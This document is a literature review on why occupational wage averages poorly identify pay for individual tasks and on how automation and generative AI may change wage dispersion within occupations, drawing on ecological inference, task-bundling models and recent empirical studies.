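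Bundling interferes with this adjustment because a worker has to take all of their skills to one job. Hernnäs (2020), in *Automation, Task Content and Occupations when Skills and Tasks are Bundled*, gives the example of a used-car salesperson, who needs interpersonal, numerical and manual skills and cannot also be a teacher and a plumber. A dealership that pays more than other employers for persuasion can pay less for numerical skill and still attract people who are better at persuading than at arithmetic.

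Heckman and Scheinkman (1987), in *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings*, derived conditions under which workers' characteristics have the same price in every sector even though workers cannot sell them separately. They tested uniform pricing on US data and rejected it. Their paper and the others in this group are about the prices of skills rather than tasks, but if a skill's price differs between occupations, pay for the tasks that use it will usually differ too.

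*Unbundling Labor* (Edmond and Mongey, 2021) presents a model in which each skill earns the same in every occupation when occupations use skills in sufficiently similar proportions. When the proportions differ enough, each skill earns more in the occupations that use it intensively. This creates a problem for estimating task pay from occupational averages. Separating the effects of different tasks in a regression requires occupations with very different task mixes, but equal pay for a task across occupations is most plausible when their mixes are similar.

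Assuming that a task pays the same in every occupation can produce estimates outside the range of what it actually pays. Suppose one occupation spends 75% of its time on task A and another spends 25%, with the rest spent on task B. If A pays $60 and B pays $20 in both, average wages are $50 and $30, and solving the two equations recovers $60 and $20 exactly. Now suppose that A pays $60 in the first occupation and $40 in the second, while B pays $20 in the first and $24 in the second, so that each task pays more in the occupation that does more of it. Average wages are then $50 and $28. A researcher who assumes equal task pay would conclude that A pays $61 and B pays $17, although A pays at most $60 and B at least $20.

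A researcher who wrongly assumes that each task pays the same in every occupation can't detect the mistake from average wages if there are only two occupations and two tasks. If there are many more occupations than task categories, the researcher can at least check whether one set of task prices comes close to fitting the average wages in all the occupations. A poor fit would be evidence against equal task pay, although errors in the task shares could also cause it.

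### Ecological inference

A more general form of this problem arises in ecological inference, which uses data on groups to learn about individuals. The sociologist Robinson gave the classic warning about it in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over.

Across the nine geographic divisions of the United States, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. For immigrants, the two correlations had opposite signs. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country, a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, and the correlation across divisions was −0.619.

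Robinson explained the discrepancy with a two-by-two table for each division, showing how many Black and white residents could and could not read. The correlation across divisions uses only the row and column totals, while the correlation across individuals depends on the numbers inside the tables. Many sets of inside numbers fit the same totals.

For task pay, occupations correspond to the divisions, average task shares and average wages to the totals, and pay for each task to the entries inside the table. Occupations whose members spend a lot of time on email probably have above-average wages, but that doesn't show that employers pay well for an hour of email. People who write many emails may also make decisions or manage staff, and their wages may reflect that work.

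The size of the groups also affects the correlations. When Robinson used the 48 states in place of the nine divisions, the two correlations weakened to 0.773 and −0.526. He argued that merging areas usually makes such correlations stronger. If the same holds for jobs, tasks and wages could look more closely related across broad occupational groups than across detailed occupations, without the broad groups being any more informative about task pay.

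### Bounds instead of estimates

One response is to calculate the range of pay for each task that is consistent with the data. Duncan and Davis proposed this approach for ecological inference in 1953, and it extends easily to wages. Suppose workers in an occupation earn $40 on average and split their time equally between tasks A and B, and that no task pays less than $15 or more than $100. Average pay for A must then be between $15 and $65, because anything higher would put B below $15. The same range applies to B, so we cannot tell from these data which task pays more.

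If A instead takes 80% of the time, its average pay must lie between $25 and $46.25, but pay for B could still be anything from $15 to $100. The average wage is therefore fairly informative about pay for a task that dominates an occupation and almost useless for a minor one. Few occupations have a dominant task. Freund and Mann estimate that a single category takes up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations.

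Average wages also cannot rule out that all tasks in a mixed occupation pay the same. If A and B both pay $40, the average is $40 whatever the task shares are. Moon (2024), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, applies the same reasoning to school districts by giving every type of student the district's average result. Her method produced a very wide range of possible gaps in pass rates between types of students when she applied it to exam results in Rhode Island. The data rejected her further assumption that each type of student had the same pass rate in every district, which is the counterpart of assuming that each task pays the same in every occupation.

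Weaker assumptions can narrow the range. In the example with equal task shares, a researcher who is confident that A pays at least as much as B can place A between $40 and $65 and B between $15 and $40, which halves both ranges. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives bounds from assumptions about signs, although those assumptions concern how outcomes vary with group membership and with the makeup of the area. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) collected 459 datasets in which the true answer was known. In those that met their conditions, their method made the Duncan and Davis range about 45% narrower on average and still contained the truth more than 97% of the time.

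That record is encouraging, but the datasets came from public health, political science and sociology. No similar collection seems to include the true pay for each task, so nobody can say how often such a method would succeed with wages. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely test how far their results depend on the assumptions, which seems especially important here.

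*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) notes that economists tend to see ecological inference as a problem of combining datasets. In *Regressions, Short and Long*, Cross and Manski (2000) considered a researcher who has one source on outcomes by group and another on characteristics by group, but none that links the two for the same people. Someone with a wage survey and a task survey that share only occupational titles has the same problem. Cross and Manski showed how to calculate the exact set of answers consistent with both sources if the outcome takes a limited number of values, and Molinari and Peski (2006) extended the result in *Generalization of a Result on "Regressions, Short and Long"*.

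In this approach, known as partial identification, the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the trade-off that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible.

Partial identification can use the spread of wages as well as the average. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, studied data that mix observations from a population of interest with others, where the researcher knows the largest possible share of the others. In the wage setting, the population of interest could be specialists in one task. If two of the five clerks who earn $16, $20, $24, $28 and $32 do nothing but match invoices, their average wage must lie between $18, if they are the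 lowest-paid pair, and $30, if they are the highest-paid. If four of the five are specialists, the range narrows to between $22 and $26.

This works because a specialist's wage is the pay for one task, so it fails for workers who mix tasks. In the earlier example, everyone in the occupation splits the week evenly between A and B and earns $40. A researcher who knew only that A takes up half of all hours, and inferred that half of the workers specialize in A, would calculate that the lower and upper bounds on A's pay are both $40, when A actually pays $60.

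Yin and Ogut recently applied this approach to AI, using employment instead of wages. Exposure scores based on chatbot conversations give too much weight to occupations whose members use chatbots heavily. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment with the original scores, then again after adjusting the weights to match the US workforce, and they treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The adjustment shrank the estimate by 93%, to about zero, for scores based on Anthropic's Claude, and by 42% for scores based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users are closer to the general workforce. The range is valid only if the mix of tasks that users bring to a chatbot distorts the scores in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, which current data cannot confirm.

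### Workers who enter and leave

Even knowing task shares and task pay exactly on one date would not explain a change in dispersion over time, because the workers may not be the same. In the occupation with wages of $50 and $30, pay for tasks A and B could stay at $60 and $20 while the workers change. If everyone who earns $30 leaves, the average wage rises from $40 to $50 and the standard deviation falls from $10 to zero. If nobody leaves but a third group of equal size joins, doing only B for $20, the average falls to $33.33 and the standard deviation rises to about $12.47.

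Edmond and Mongey point out that if an occupation uses a single skill, and everyone in it receives the same price for that skill, a change in the price affects wage inequality within the occupation only by changing who chooses to work there. A 10% fall in the price cuts every wage by 10%, which leaves the variance of log wages unchanged unless some people respond by leaving or joining.

Automation gives people reasons to change occupations, so the mix of workers in an occupation is likely to change at the same time as the pay for its tasks. Freund and Mann divide the change in an occupation's average wage after automation into four parts. The first is the combined effect of displacement and higher productivity, which shifts everyone's log wage by the same amount. The second, the task shift, depends on whether the average person in the economy is better or worse at the remaining tasks than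 at the automated one. The third, selection, accounts for the possibility that people who chose the occupation are unusually good at the task they have just lost. The fourth, re-sorting, is the effect of people joining and leaving the occupation.

An earlier version of Freund and Mann (2026) simulates automation by large language models. Average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, largely because workers change occupations. Workers who were already in an occupation tend to do worse the more exposed it is. Someone who excelled at processing records loses that advantage and takes a pay cut by moving to their next-best occupation, but the old occupation's average does not include that loss. People who had avoided office work because they were poor at processing records take it up. These results are projections from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, not observed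 changes. The 2026 version drops that restriction and finds that, on average, moderate exposure helps workers and high exposure harms them, with large differences within occupations.

Changes in the workforce unrelated to automation can have the same effect. Boerma and colleagues used their model of how workers match with jobs to separate the effects of changes in workers and changes in jobs in the US between 1980 and 2005. The share of earnings dispersion that lies within occupations would have risen by 16 percentage points if only the distribution of workers' skills had changed, and fallen by 4 points if only the distribution of jobs had changed. On these estimates, a study that attributed the whole increase within occupations to new technology would have mistaken the effect of changes in workers' skills for an effect of technology.

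## Models in which each worker performs a bundle of tasks

If software takes over the same task in two occupations, pay can rise in one and fall in the other, depending on which tasks remain and how they fit together. The rent model leaves this out because each of its workers performs a single task. Several other models focus on bundles of tasks, but most of them concern average pay, and only some have implications for how much wages vary within an occupation.

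Bundling also changes how tasks are priced. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that when people can buy and sell tasks separately, each task has a market price that does not depend on who does it. When a job bundles tasks and the worker can shift time between them, the implicit price of each task depends on that worker's relative skills. Suppose a clerk can either match 30 invoices or settle two disputes in an hour. A settled dispute is then worth 15 matched invoices for that clerk, but only five for a colleague who can match 20 invoices or settle four disputes in the same time. Both clerks work in the same occupation, and payroll records don't include either price.

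### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to do specific tasks, and they rank all tasks on a single scale, so that someone who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one. The lowest-ranked tasks are generic ones that almost anyone can do, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes. An occupation combines tasks from different points on the scale, and its workers must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. Autor and Thompson do not model why employers bundle tasks, but they suggest that splitting them up often takes too much communication. For example, professionals who travel usually file their own expense claims because only they know what each expense was for.

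Suppose an occupation combines a generic task, one that 70% of workers can do, and one that only 40% can do. At first, 40% of workers qualify for the job. If a machine takes over the hardest task, 70% qualify, more people enter and pay falls. If a machine takes over the middle task instead, still only 40% qualify, and each worker has more time for the hardest task. Workers then produce more and their pay rises.

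Autor and Thompson also predict that when automation removes an occupation's easier tasks, its employment falls relative to other occupations because the job then demands more expertise. This part of the argument seems weaker because, under the model's entry rule, the same 40% still qualify after a machine takes over the middle task. Fewer would qualify only if the remaining work also became harder. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also fall because fewer, more productive workers may be enough to meet demand, but they exclude this from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices.

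### Comparing task lists from 1977 and 2018

To test these predictions, Autor and Thompson compared each occupation's tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET, with its tasks in O\*NET in 2018. The two sources often word the same task differently, so the researchers converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between old and new descriptions. They treated two descriptions as the same task if their embeddings were close enough. They counted old tasks without a close match as removed and new tasks without one as added.

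Their measure of expertise uses the words in a task description but not what those words mean. A word scores high if it is rare in general writing and its subject is easy to guess when it appears. "Amortization" would presumably score higher than "carry". The researchers took word frequencies from a guide for educators and averaged the scores across each occupation's tasks. Occupations with higher scores pay more. The method doesn't require anyone to judge how difficult a task is, but plain words can describe difficult work. Also, neither task list records how many hours each task takes.

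Autor and Thompson call a task expert if it scores above the occupation's own starting level of expertise, so the same task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, relative wages rose where occupations gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones, and fell where the reverse happened. Employment tended to fall where expertise rose, as they had predicted. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank but did not pay less.

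The two example occupations both involved a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving and decisions that require training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert work, such as flagging items priced below the government support price, and were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly wage in 1980 | Hourly wage in 2018 |
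|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average inflation-adjusted wage rose by 39%, while inventory clerks' fell by 13%. Inventory clerks earned more in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more. An exposure score that counted only routine tasks would have missed this divergence.

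Employers may add or remove tasks in response to changes in pay, so a correlation between tasks and pay does not show which caused the other. Autor and Thompson partly address this by calculating how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all of its 1977 routine tasks, a measure that later events cannot have influenced. Wages fell in occupations with a predicted loss of expertise. In occupations with a predicted gain, wages rose and relative employment fell, which may explain why employment in routine occupations has shrunk for decades while their wages have often held up.

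Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, used the same editions of the task lists but asked whether people in other occupations do the same tasks. They also matched the lists differently, using a language model to decide whether each unmatched task had disappeared, merged into a broader one or split into several. The 1977 source has about 115,000 task entries and the 2018 source about 20,000, so many old tasks survive as part of a broader description. "Counts bananas", for example, has a low similarity score with "Counts or weighs and bundles items", although the second covers the first.

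With this matching, the share of tasks that an occupation gained or lost had almost no relationship to its wage growth, unless the tasks were new to the whole economy or had vanished from it. The uniqueness of an occupation's tasks mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in uniqueness was associated with wages about 45% higher, after adjustment for changes in workers' education, age, sex and ethnicity. This may be because employers can replace workers more easily when people in many other occupations already do the same tasks.

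The estimate for unadjusted wages is much less certain, at 0.26 log points with a standard error of 0.15, and it falls to 0.07 without controls for 12 broad occupational groups. The adjustment removes some of the effect of people entering and leaving an occupation, but it cannot account for changes in task skills that education and age do not capture. Widely shared tasks are also probably easier on average, so uniqueness and expertise may partly measure the same thing. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon present their results as associations and study only average wages.

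### Workers with different skills

In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation is equally productive in it. Freund and Mann instead give each worker a separate level of skill at every task, and workers tend to choose occupations that reward what they are good at. In one of their examples, workers in an occupation spend 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of their time on four tasks. If a machine takes over the first task, the shares of the other three rise proportionally, to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%.

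Leaving aside random variation, the change in the log wage of a worker who stays is

Δ ln w = Δm + s(r − k)

where Δm is a change common to everyone in the occupation, s is the automated task's share of time, k is the worker's log skill at that task, and r is the worker's average log skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by their new shares. Workers lose relative to their colleagues if they were unusually good at the automated task compared with the rest of the job.

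Suppose lawyers spend 20% of their time on documents and 80% with clients, and two of them earn the same wage. One is 0.4 log points better with documents and 0.1 worse with clients. If software takes over the documents, that lawyer will earn about 10% less than the other. Now suppose the two are equally good with clients and one is 0.4 log points better with documents. That lawyer earns about 8% more before automation and the same afterwards. The occupation's exposure is 20% in both cases, but automation creates a wage gap in the first and removes one in the second.

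Nobody observes these skills directly, so Freund and Mann estimate them from the wages people earn and the occupations they choose. In their example, software engineers only code, while economists split their time evenly between coding and writing. If someone earns 20% more than an average person would as a software engineer but only 5% more as an economist, their coding is 20% above average and their writing about 8% below. If they have only ever worked as an economist, their decision not to become a software engineer suggests a limit on how good their coding is.

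They applied this method to 6,033 Americans whom a survey followed from 1979 to 2018, sorted into 93 occupational groups. The task shares come from time diaries that a language model wrote for each occupation. On average, 37% of workers changed groups each year. This seems high for such broad groups, and if some of the moves are recording errors, they will distort the skill estimates.

Freund and Mann then project the effects of large language models automating part of each task, in proportion to existing exposure ratings. On average, workers gain at moderate exposure because they have more time for what they do best, and lose at high exposure because machines take over the tasks that attracted them to the occupation. This pattern disappears if the task shares are held fixed.

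People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who gain chose the occupation for tasks that AI does not automate. Those who lose stay because their potential pay also falls in occupations that need similar skills, which are the ones they would be most likely to move to. People who switch into highly exposed occupations also tend to gain.

To check their model, Freund and Mann replaced the pre-2000 task shares with post-2000 ones. The model then reproduced the rise in the return to social skills that other researchers have measured. It also matches the number of people in each occupation well (a correlation of 0.94), but average wages less closely (0.49).

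The model is less accurate about how wage variance divides between and within occupations. Differences between occupations account for 30% of the variance of log wages in the data but only 13% in the model. Because the model's overall spread is also slightly larger, it has about 40% more variance within occupations than the data. The model also has no rents and no differences between employers. If some people earn more for years because they work for a generous employer, the estimates may treat the extra pay as skill. I would therefore put more weight on the model's explanation of why colleagues can fare differently than on the size of the differences it projects.

 

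### Tasks whose value depends on other tasks

Exposure scores usually add up an occupation's tasks one by one. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out that this assumes automating one task has no effect on how productive workers are at the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop this assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the qualities of all tasks multiply, so poor work on one task reduces the value of the rest. Workers have a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over a task, they spend the freed time on the remaining ones.

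Suppose a clerk has six hours a day for matching invoices, reconciling accounts and settling disputes. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the three qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, which is what the clerk achieves by spending two hours on each.

| Tasks automated | Clerk's hours on each remaining task | Value of the day's work |
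|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Matching | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Matching and reconciling | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| All three | – | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

With two of the three tasks automated, average exposure is 67%, but the clerk's remaining work is more valuable than before. Automating disputes as well would reduce the value of the day's work from 24 to 8. If machines cost nothing, automating the first task is worthwhile at a quality of 0.9, but once the other two tasks are automated, a machine for disputes needs a quality above 6.

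Whether the clerk's pay rises with the value of the work depends on the cost of the machines, on demand, and on how many other people can settle disputes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes both possibilities for lawyers whose document review is automated. They may give clients better service and attract more work, or firms may need fewer of them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labor income can rise under partial automation and that standard exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. These results are theoretical, and it is not yet known how many occupations fit the multiplicative model.

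In Hampole and colleagues' (2025) model, higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation's workers, but for a given average, demand is higher when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Autor and Thompson explain that workers can shift effort from the more exposed tasks to the less exposed ones, which offsets some or all of the wage loss. Suppose one occupation has three equally important tasks with exposures of 90%, 0% and 0%, and another has three with 30% each. Average exposure is 30% in both, but only workers in the first occupation have unexposed tasks to move to.

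Hampole and colleagues used résumés and job postings to measure exposure separately for each firm and year. This allows for differences between employers, which Freund and Mann's model does not. But Hampole and colleagues assume that workers start out identical, so their model cannot explain why two people with the same job at the same firm would fare differently.

The order of tasks can matter as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence in which AI can complete several adjacent tasks before a person checks the result. Suppose a data scientist needs 15 minutes to run an analysis, and checking any AI output takes 20 minutes. AI succeeds at each task 80% of the time, and the data scientist repeats the process until the output passes. Using AI for the analysis alone takes 25 minutes on average, so doing it by hand is quicker. But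 if AI is already drafting the report that follows, a single check can cover both tasks. Both then take about 31 minutes in total, compared with 40 if the data scientist runs the analysis and AI only drafts the report.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on the use of Anthropic's Claude. Tasks that AI performs tend to be adjacent in the workflow, and among similar tasks, AI is more likely to perform those whose neighboring tasks it also performs. AI performs a smaller share of the work where exposed tasks are scattered through the workflow. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers took it from documented business processes and, for O\*NET occupations, from a language model. The findings concern AI use, not pay. In the model, wages stay fixed in the short run and later adjust to the skills each job requires.

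### Jobs that employers redraw

Most of these models keep the boundaries of occupations fixed, but employers can also change which tasks make up a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarizes work in which Garicano, Li and Wu distinguish weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. AI can remove a task from a weak bundle and leave a narrower job, while the tasks in a strong bundle complement each other enough to stay together.

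In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read images, leaving the radiologist to consult with physicians. The hospital could add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job, or it could give consultation to a senior clinician and oversight to a specialist. The broad job rewards people who are reasonably good at both tasks, while the narrow jobs reward people who are very good at one.

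Studies that compare pay in more and less exposed occupations can misestimate the effect of exposure if they ignore how employers redraw jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that the bias can go in either direction, depending on whether employers split jobs or combine them. If the price of each level of expertise stays the same, a job's wage changes when the task that requires the most expertise changes. AI can cause employers to redraw jobs without automating any task, by making it easier to hand work from one person to another.

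Demirer and colleagues' model also does not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. Broader jobs raise wage costs because workers need more skills, but they reduce coordination costs. AI can lower both kinds of cost, so the net effect on the breadth of jobs is ambiguous.

### Predictions for wage dispersion

The models differ most in how they treat variation among workers in the same occupation, and several make no prediction about wage dispersion.

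| Model | Wage dispersion within an occupation | Other facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson | Silent, because all qualified workers in an occupation earn the same | How pay varies among qualified workers, and who enters |
| Freund and Mann | Can rise or fall | Task shares, each worker's skill at each task, and who enters and leaves |
| Gans and Goldfarb | No prediction in their main results, but can fall or stay the same if workers' skills differ | How task qualities combine, how workers use freed time, and their skills |
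| Hampole and colleagues | Silent about differences in skill, because workers start out identical | Exposure of each task at each firm, and pay differences between firms |
| Demirer and colleagues | No direct prediction, but could rise if employers draw job boundaries differently | Order of tasks, cost of checking AI output, and skills each job requires |

The prediction depends on how tasks combine, even when the workers and the automated task are the same. Suppose an occupation has three equally important tasks, a machine takes over one of them, and pay is proportional to what each worker produces. The next table shows how much more one clerk earns than another, before and after automation, if the first is 20% better at some or all of the tasks. The figures use Freund and Mann's wage equation and an extension of Gans and Goldfarb's model to workers with different skills.

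| Where the better clerk is 20% better | Freund and Mann: before and after | Gans and Goldfarb, extended: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 20% and 20% | 73% and 44% |
| Only the automated task | 6% and 0% | 20% and 0% |
| Only the two remaining tasks | 13% and 20% | 44% and 44% |

In Freund and Mann's equation, the weights on a worker's skills always add up to one, so the remaining skills count for more after automation. In the multiplicative model, each skill counts fully before and after automation, which removes one of them. A clerk who is better at everything therefore keeps the same wage lead in Freund and Mann's model but loses much of it in the multiplicative model. If the wage gap between clerks narrowed, a researcher could not tell from that alone whether the clerks differed only in the automated task or whether their skills multiplied.

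The effect of automation on inequality also depends on how good the technology is. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers let workers choose whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to the technology. They find that as the technology improves, inequality often falls at first and then rises. Suppose a clerk's hourly pay in dollars is skill at matching invoices multiplied by skill at settling disputes. One clerk has skills of 4 and 6 and earns $24, and another has skills of 8 and 4 and earns $32. Free matching software with a skill of 5⅓ raises the first clerk's pay to $32, which closes the gap. The second clerk is already better at matching than the software and has no reason to use it. When the software's skill reaches 8, the first clerk earns $48 and the second still earns $32.

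If the higher-paid clerk were better at disputes too, with a skill of 8 in both tasks, the software would narrow the proportional gap but never reverse it. Which case is more common depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at others. Freund and Mann estimate a correlation of only 0.10 between analytical and social skills, but earlier estimates they cite range from 0.1 to 0.7.

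## Studies that use wages by occupation

Research on technology and pay mostly compares occupations, and few studies measure how much pay varies within one. Most recent studies of generative AI test only whether typical pay has fallen in occupations where AI can do more of the work.

### Pay gaps within occupations

*Within occupation wage dispersion and the task content of jobs* (van der Velde, 2020) uses European records from 2002 to 2014 that link employees to their employers. Wage differences within occupations made up about half of all wage inequality, and they were larger in occupations whose tasks complement newer technologies. This pattern remained after adjustments for various other influences. It fits the theory that machines narrow wage differences where they replace labor and widen them where they complement it.

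This study comes closest of the occupational studies to testing a task-level prediction about dispersion. It supports the claim that an occupation's wage dispersion is related to its mix of tasks. But it compares occupations with each other, and they differ in many ways. Wages may vary more among engineers than among data-entry clerks because engineers differ more in their skills or in how they divide their time. Neither explanation would mean that technology had changed what any task pays. Wage gaps among clerks may also have been narrow before computers arrived, since simple work leaves little room for one person to be much better than another.

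Boerma and colleagues can reproduce the growth of US wage dispersion within occupations between 1980 and 2005 with a model that does not divide jobs into tasks. Each job has one level of difficulty and each worker has one level of skill. Output falls when a worker's skill is below the job's difficulty, but the firm can spend money to reduce the loss, for example by buying a robotic system that helps a less skilled surgeon. One large mismatch then costs less than two medium ones, so people with very different skills end up in the same occupation at different wages.

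In the model, within-occupation variation rises by 0.23 points, to 0.36, compared with an actual rise of 0.21 points. The close fit is not surprising, because the researchers used the split of variation between and within occupations to estimate the model. The model does less well at matching the correlation between the ranking of workers and the ranking of their jobs, which rose from 0.42 to 0.53 in the data but only from 0.45 to 0.49 in the model. Still, if a model without separate tasks can generate the growth in dispersion, that growth is weak evidence for any particular model with separate tasks.

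Narrower categories do not solve the problem. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023) that about 58% of the dispersion in US earnings lies within groups of workers who share both an industry and an occupation. Differences between employers explain part of this dispersion. Firms that employ the top 5% of earners in these groups have about 45% higher labor productivity than firms that employ the bottom quarter.

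### Generative AI and typical pay

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used the US government's wage survey to follow 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025, in sectors such as information, finance and professional services. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that large language models can perform or speed up, and compared more and less exposed occupations in the same industry and year. By 2025, the median hourly wage in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to those at the 10th. They detected no change in employment. An earlier version, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared whole firms instead and found that average wages fell 4.5% in the more exposed ones.

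The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The researchers gave extra weight to occupations whose exposure was unusual for their type, so that exposure would be less correlated with remote work and other traits. With these weights, the estimated wage decline averages 4.6% over 2023 to 2025. Without them, it is about 1.3% over the same range of exposure, and with another version of the weights it is about 7%.

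Pay for new jobs fell further. In data that the company Revelio compiles from online résumés and job postings, the same contrast in exposure was associated with 8.7% lower advertised wages and 10.8% lower starting wages by mid-2026. A larger fall for new jobs is plausible because employers can change what they offer newcomers more easily than what they pay existing staff. Revelio partly estimates the starting wages from job titles, employers, locations and seniority, but the advertised wages come directly from postings.

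These results support the claim that, since the release of ChatGPT, pay has lagged in occupations where language models can do more of the work. They do not show that pay for the exposed tasks has fallen, because pay for a whole job can fall for other reasons. For example, Azar and colleagues found that moves directly to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points a year in highly exposed jobs, more than a quarter of their earlier level. Departures also became less sensitive to pay. In the most exposed fifth of the sample, a 1% higher wage reduced departures by about 5.2% before ChatGPT and by 2.9% afterward.

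When workers are less ready to leave, employers can pay them less for the same work. In a standard formula, the gap between the value of a worker's output and the wage, as a fraction of the wage, is one divided by twice the sensitivity of workers' departures to pay. In an illustrative calculation by Azar and colleagues, the gap would have grown from 9.7% to 17.0% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and from 26.7% to 36.9% in the least exposed fifth. Taken literally, and with output unchanged, this would lower pay by about 6% in the most exposed fifth and about 7% in the least exposed. Greater wage-setting power therefore does not seem to explain by itself why exposed occupations fell behind.

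A fall in an occupation's wage could result from lower demand for exposed tasks or from easier entry. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI reduces the expertise that some occupations require, which enlarges the pool of potential workers. An occupation's wage reflects both this larger pool and any gain in productivity.

### Conflicting results on pay

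Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, got a different result using payroll records from ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and mainly the same ratings of which tasks AI can do. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did not. By June 2026, their employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones.

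Neither study found a broad loss of jobs in exposed occupations. They disagree most clearly about pay for new hires. Azar and colleagues found much lower starting pay, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young hires, and slightly faster growth in starting pay for older hires in exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which may account for some of the difference. Firm size is unlikely to be the reason, because the ADP sample contains mostly larger firms and the Revelio data show the biggest declines at firms with more than 250 employees. A more likely reason is that the Revelio estimates compare occupations within the same firm and year, whereas the ADP pay results are simple trends.

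Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that stable average pay is compatible with a task-level model. The opposite wage effects that Autor and Thompson describe may cancel out, or wages may be slow to adjust. Researchers therefore cannot reject the model because average pay was stable, nor could they confirm it if pay had fallen.

Other estimates are also mixed. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis found no relationship between exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. A second paper by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín used individual wages from a household survey. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, reports an effect of −0.086 by 2026 for a move from zero to full exposure. This is close to their 2025 estimate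 from the official data, −0.083 on the same scale, but they describe the newer result as noncausal.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that AI had a positive effect on nominal wage growth, but that the effect weakened markedly after language models arrived. Over the same period, highly exposed workers increasingly switched activities within their jobs, a change that wage data by occupation would not show.

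Exposed occupations already paid more, which complicates all these comparisons. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between exposure and the logarithm of the average wage across 767 US occupations. If a shortage of cooks and cleaners raises their pay, wages in exposed occupations will fall relative to those in other occupations even if AI has no effect. Azar and colleagues found no systematic difference in wage trends before 2022, which makes a long-running cause less likely but doesn't rule out another shock at about the same time as ChatGPT.

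### Evidence on dispersion since ChatGPT

None of these studies of AI uses the gap between wage percentiles within an occupation as its main outcome. Azar and colleagues use the median from a government survey that also publishes higher and lower percentiles. The investment firm Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) reports "wage compression" in highly exposed occupations, but the phrase seems to mean slower pay growth, not narrower gaps.

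The nearest substitute is the breakdown by seniority in Azar and colleagues. By 2026, high exposure, compared with low exposure, was associated with a fall in starting wages of 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8% for senior ones. If a senior employee used to start on twice a junior's pay, the ratio would rise to about 2.12 with these changes. Junior employees over 40 also had lower starting wages, so age alone does not explain the pattern.

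This suggests that pay gaps between ranks have widened in exposed occupations, though the exact figures are less certain because Revelio uses seniority to estimate starting wages. The evidence does not show what happened among people of the same rank, or which tasks were responsible. The wider gaps could reflect the different work that junior and senior staff do, but junior staff were also the least likely to leave over pay, which may have made it easier for employers to cut their wages.

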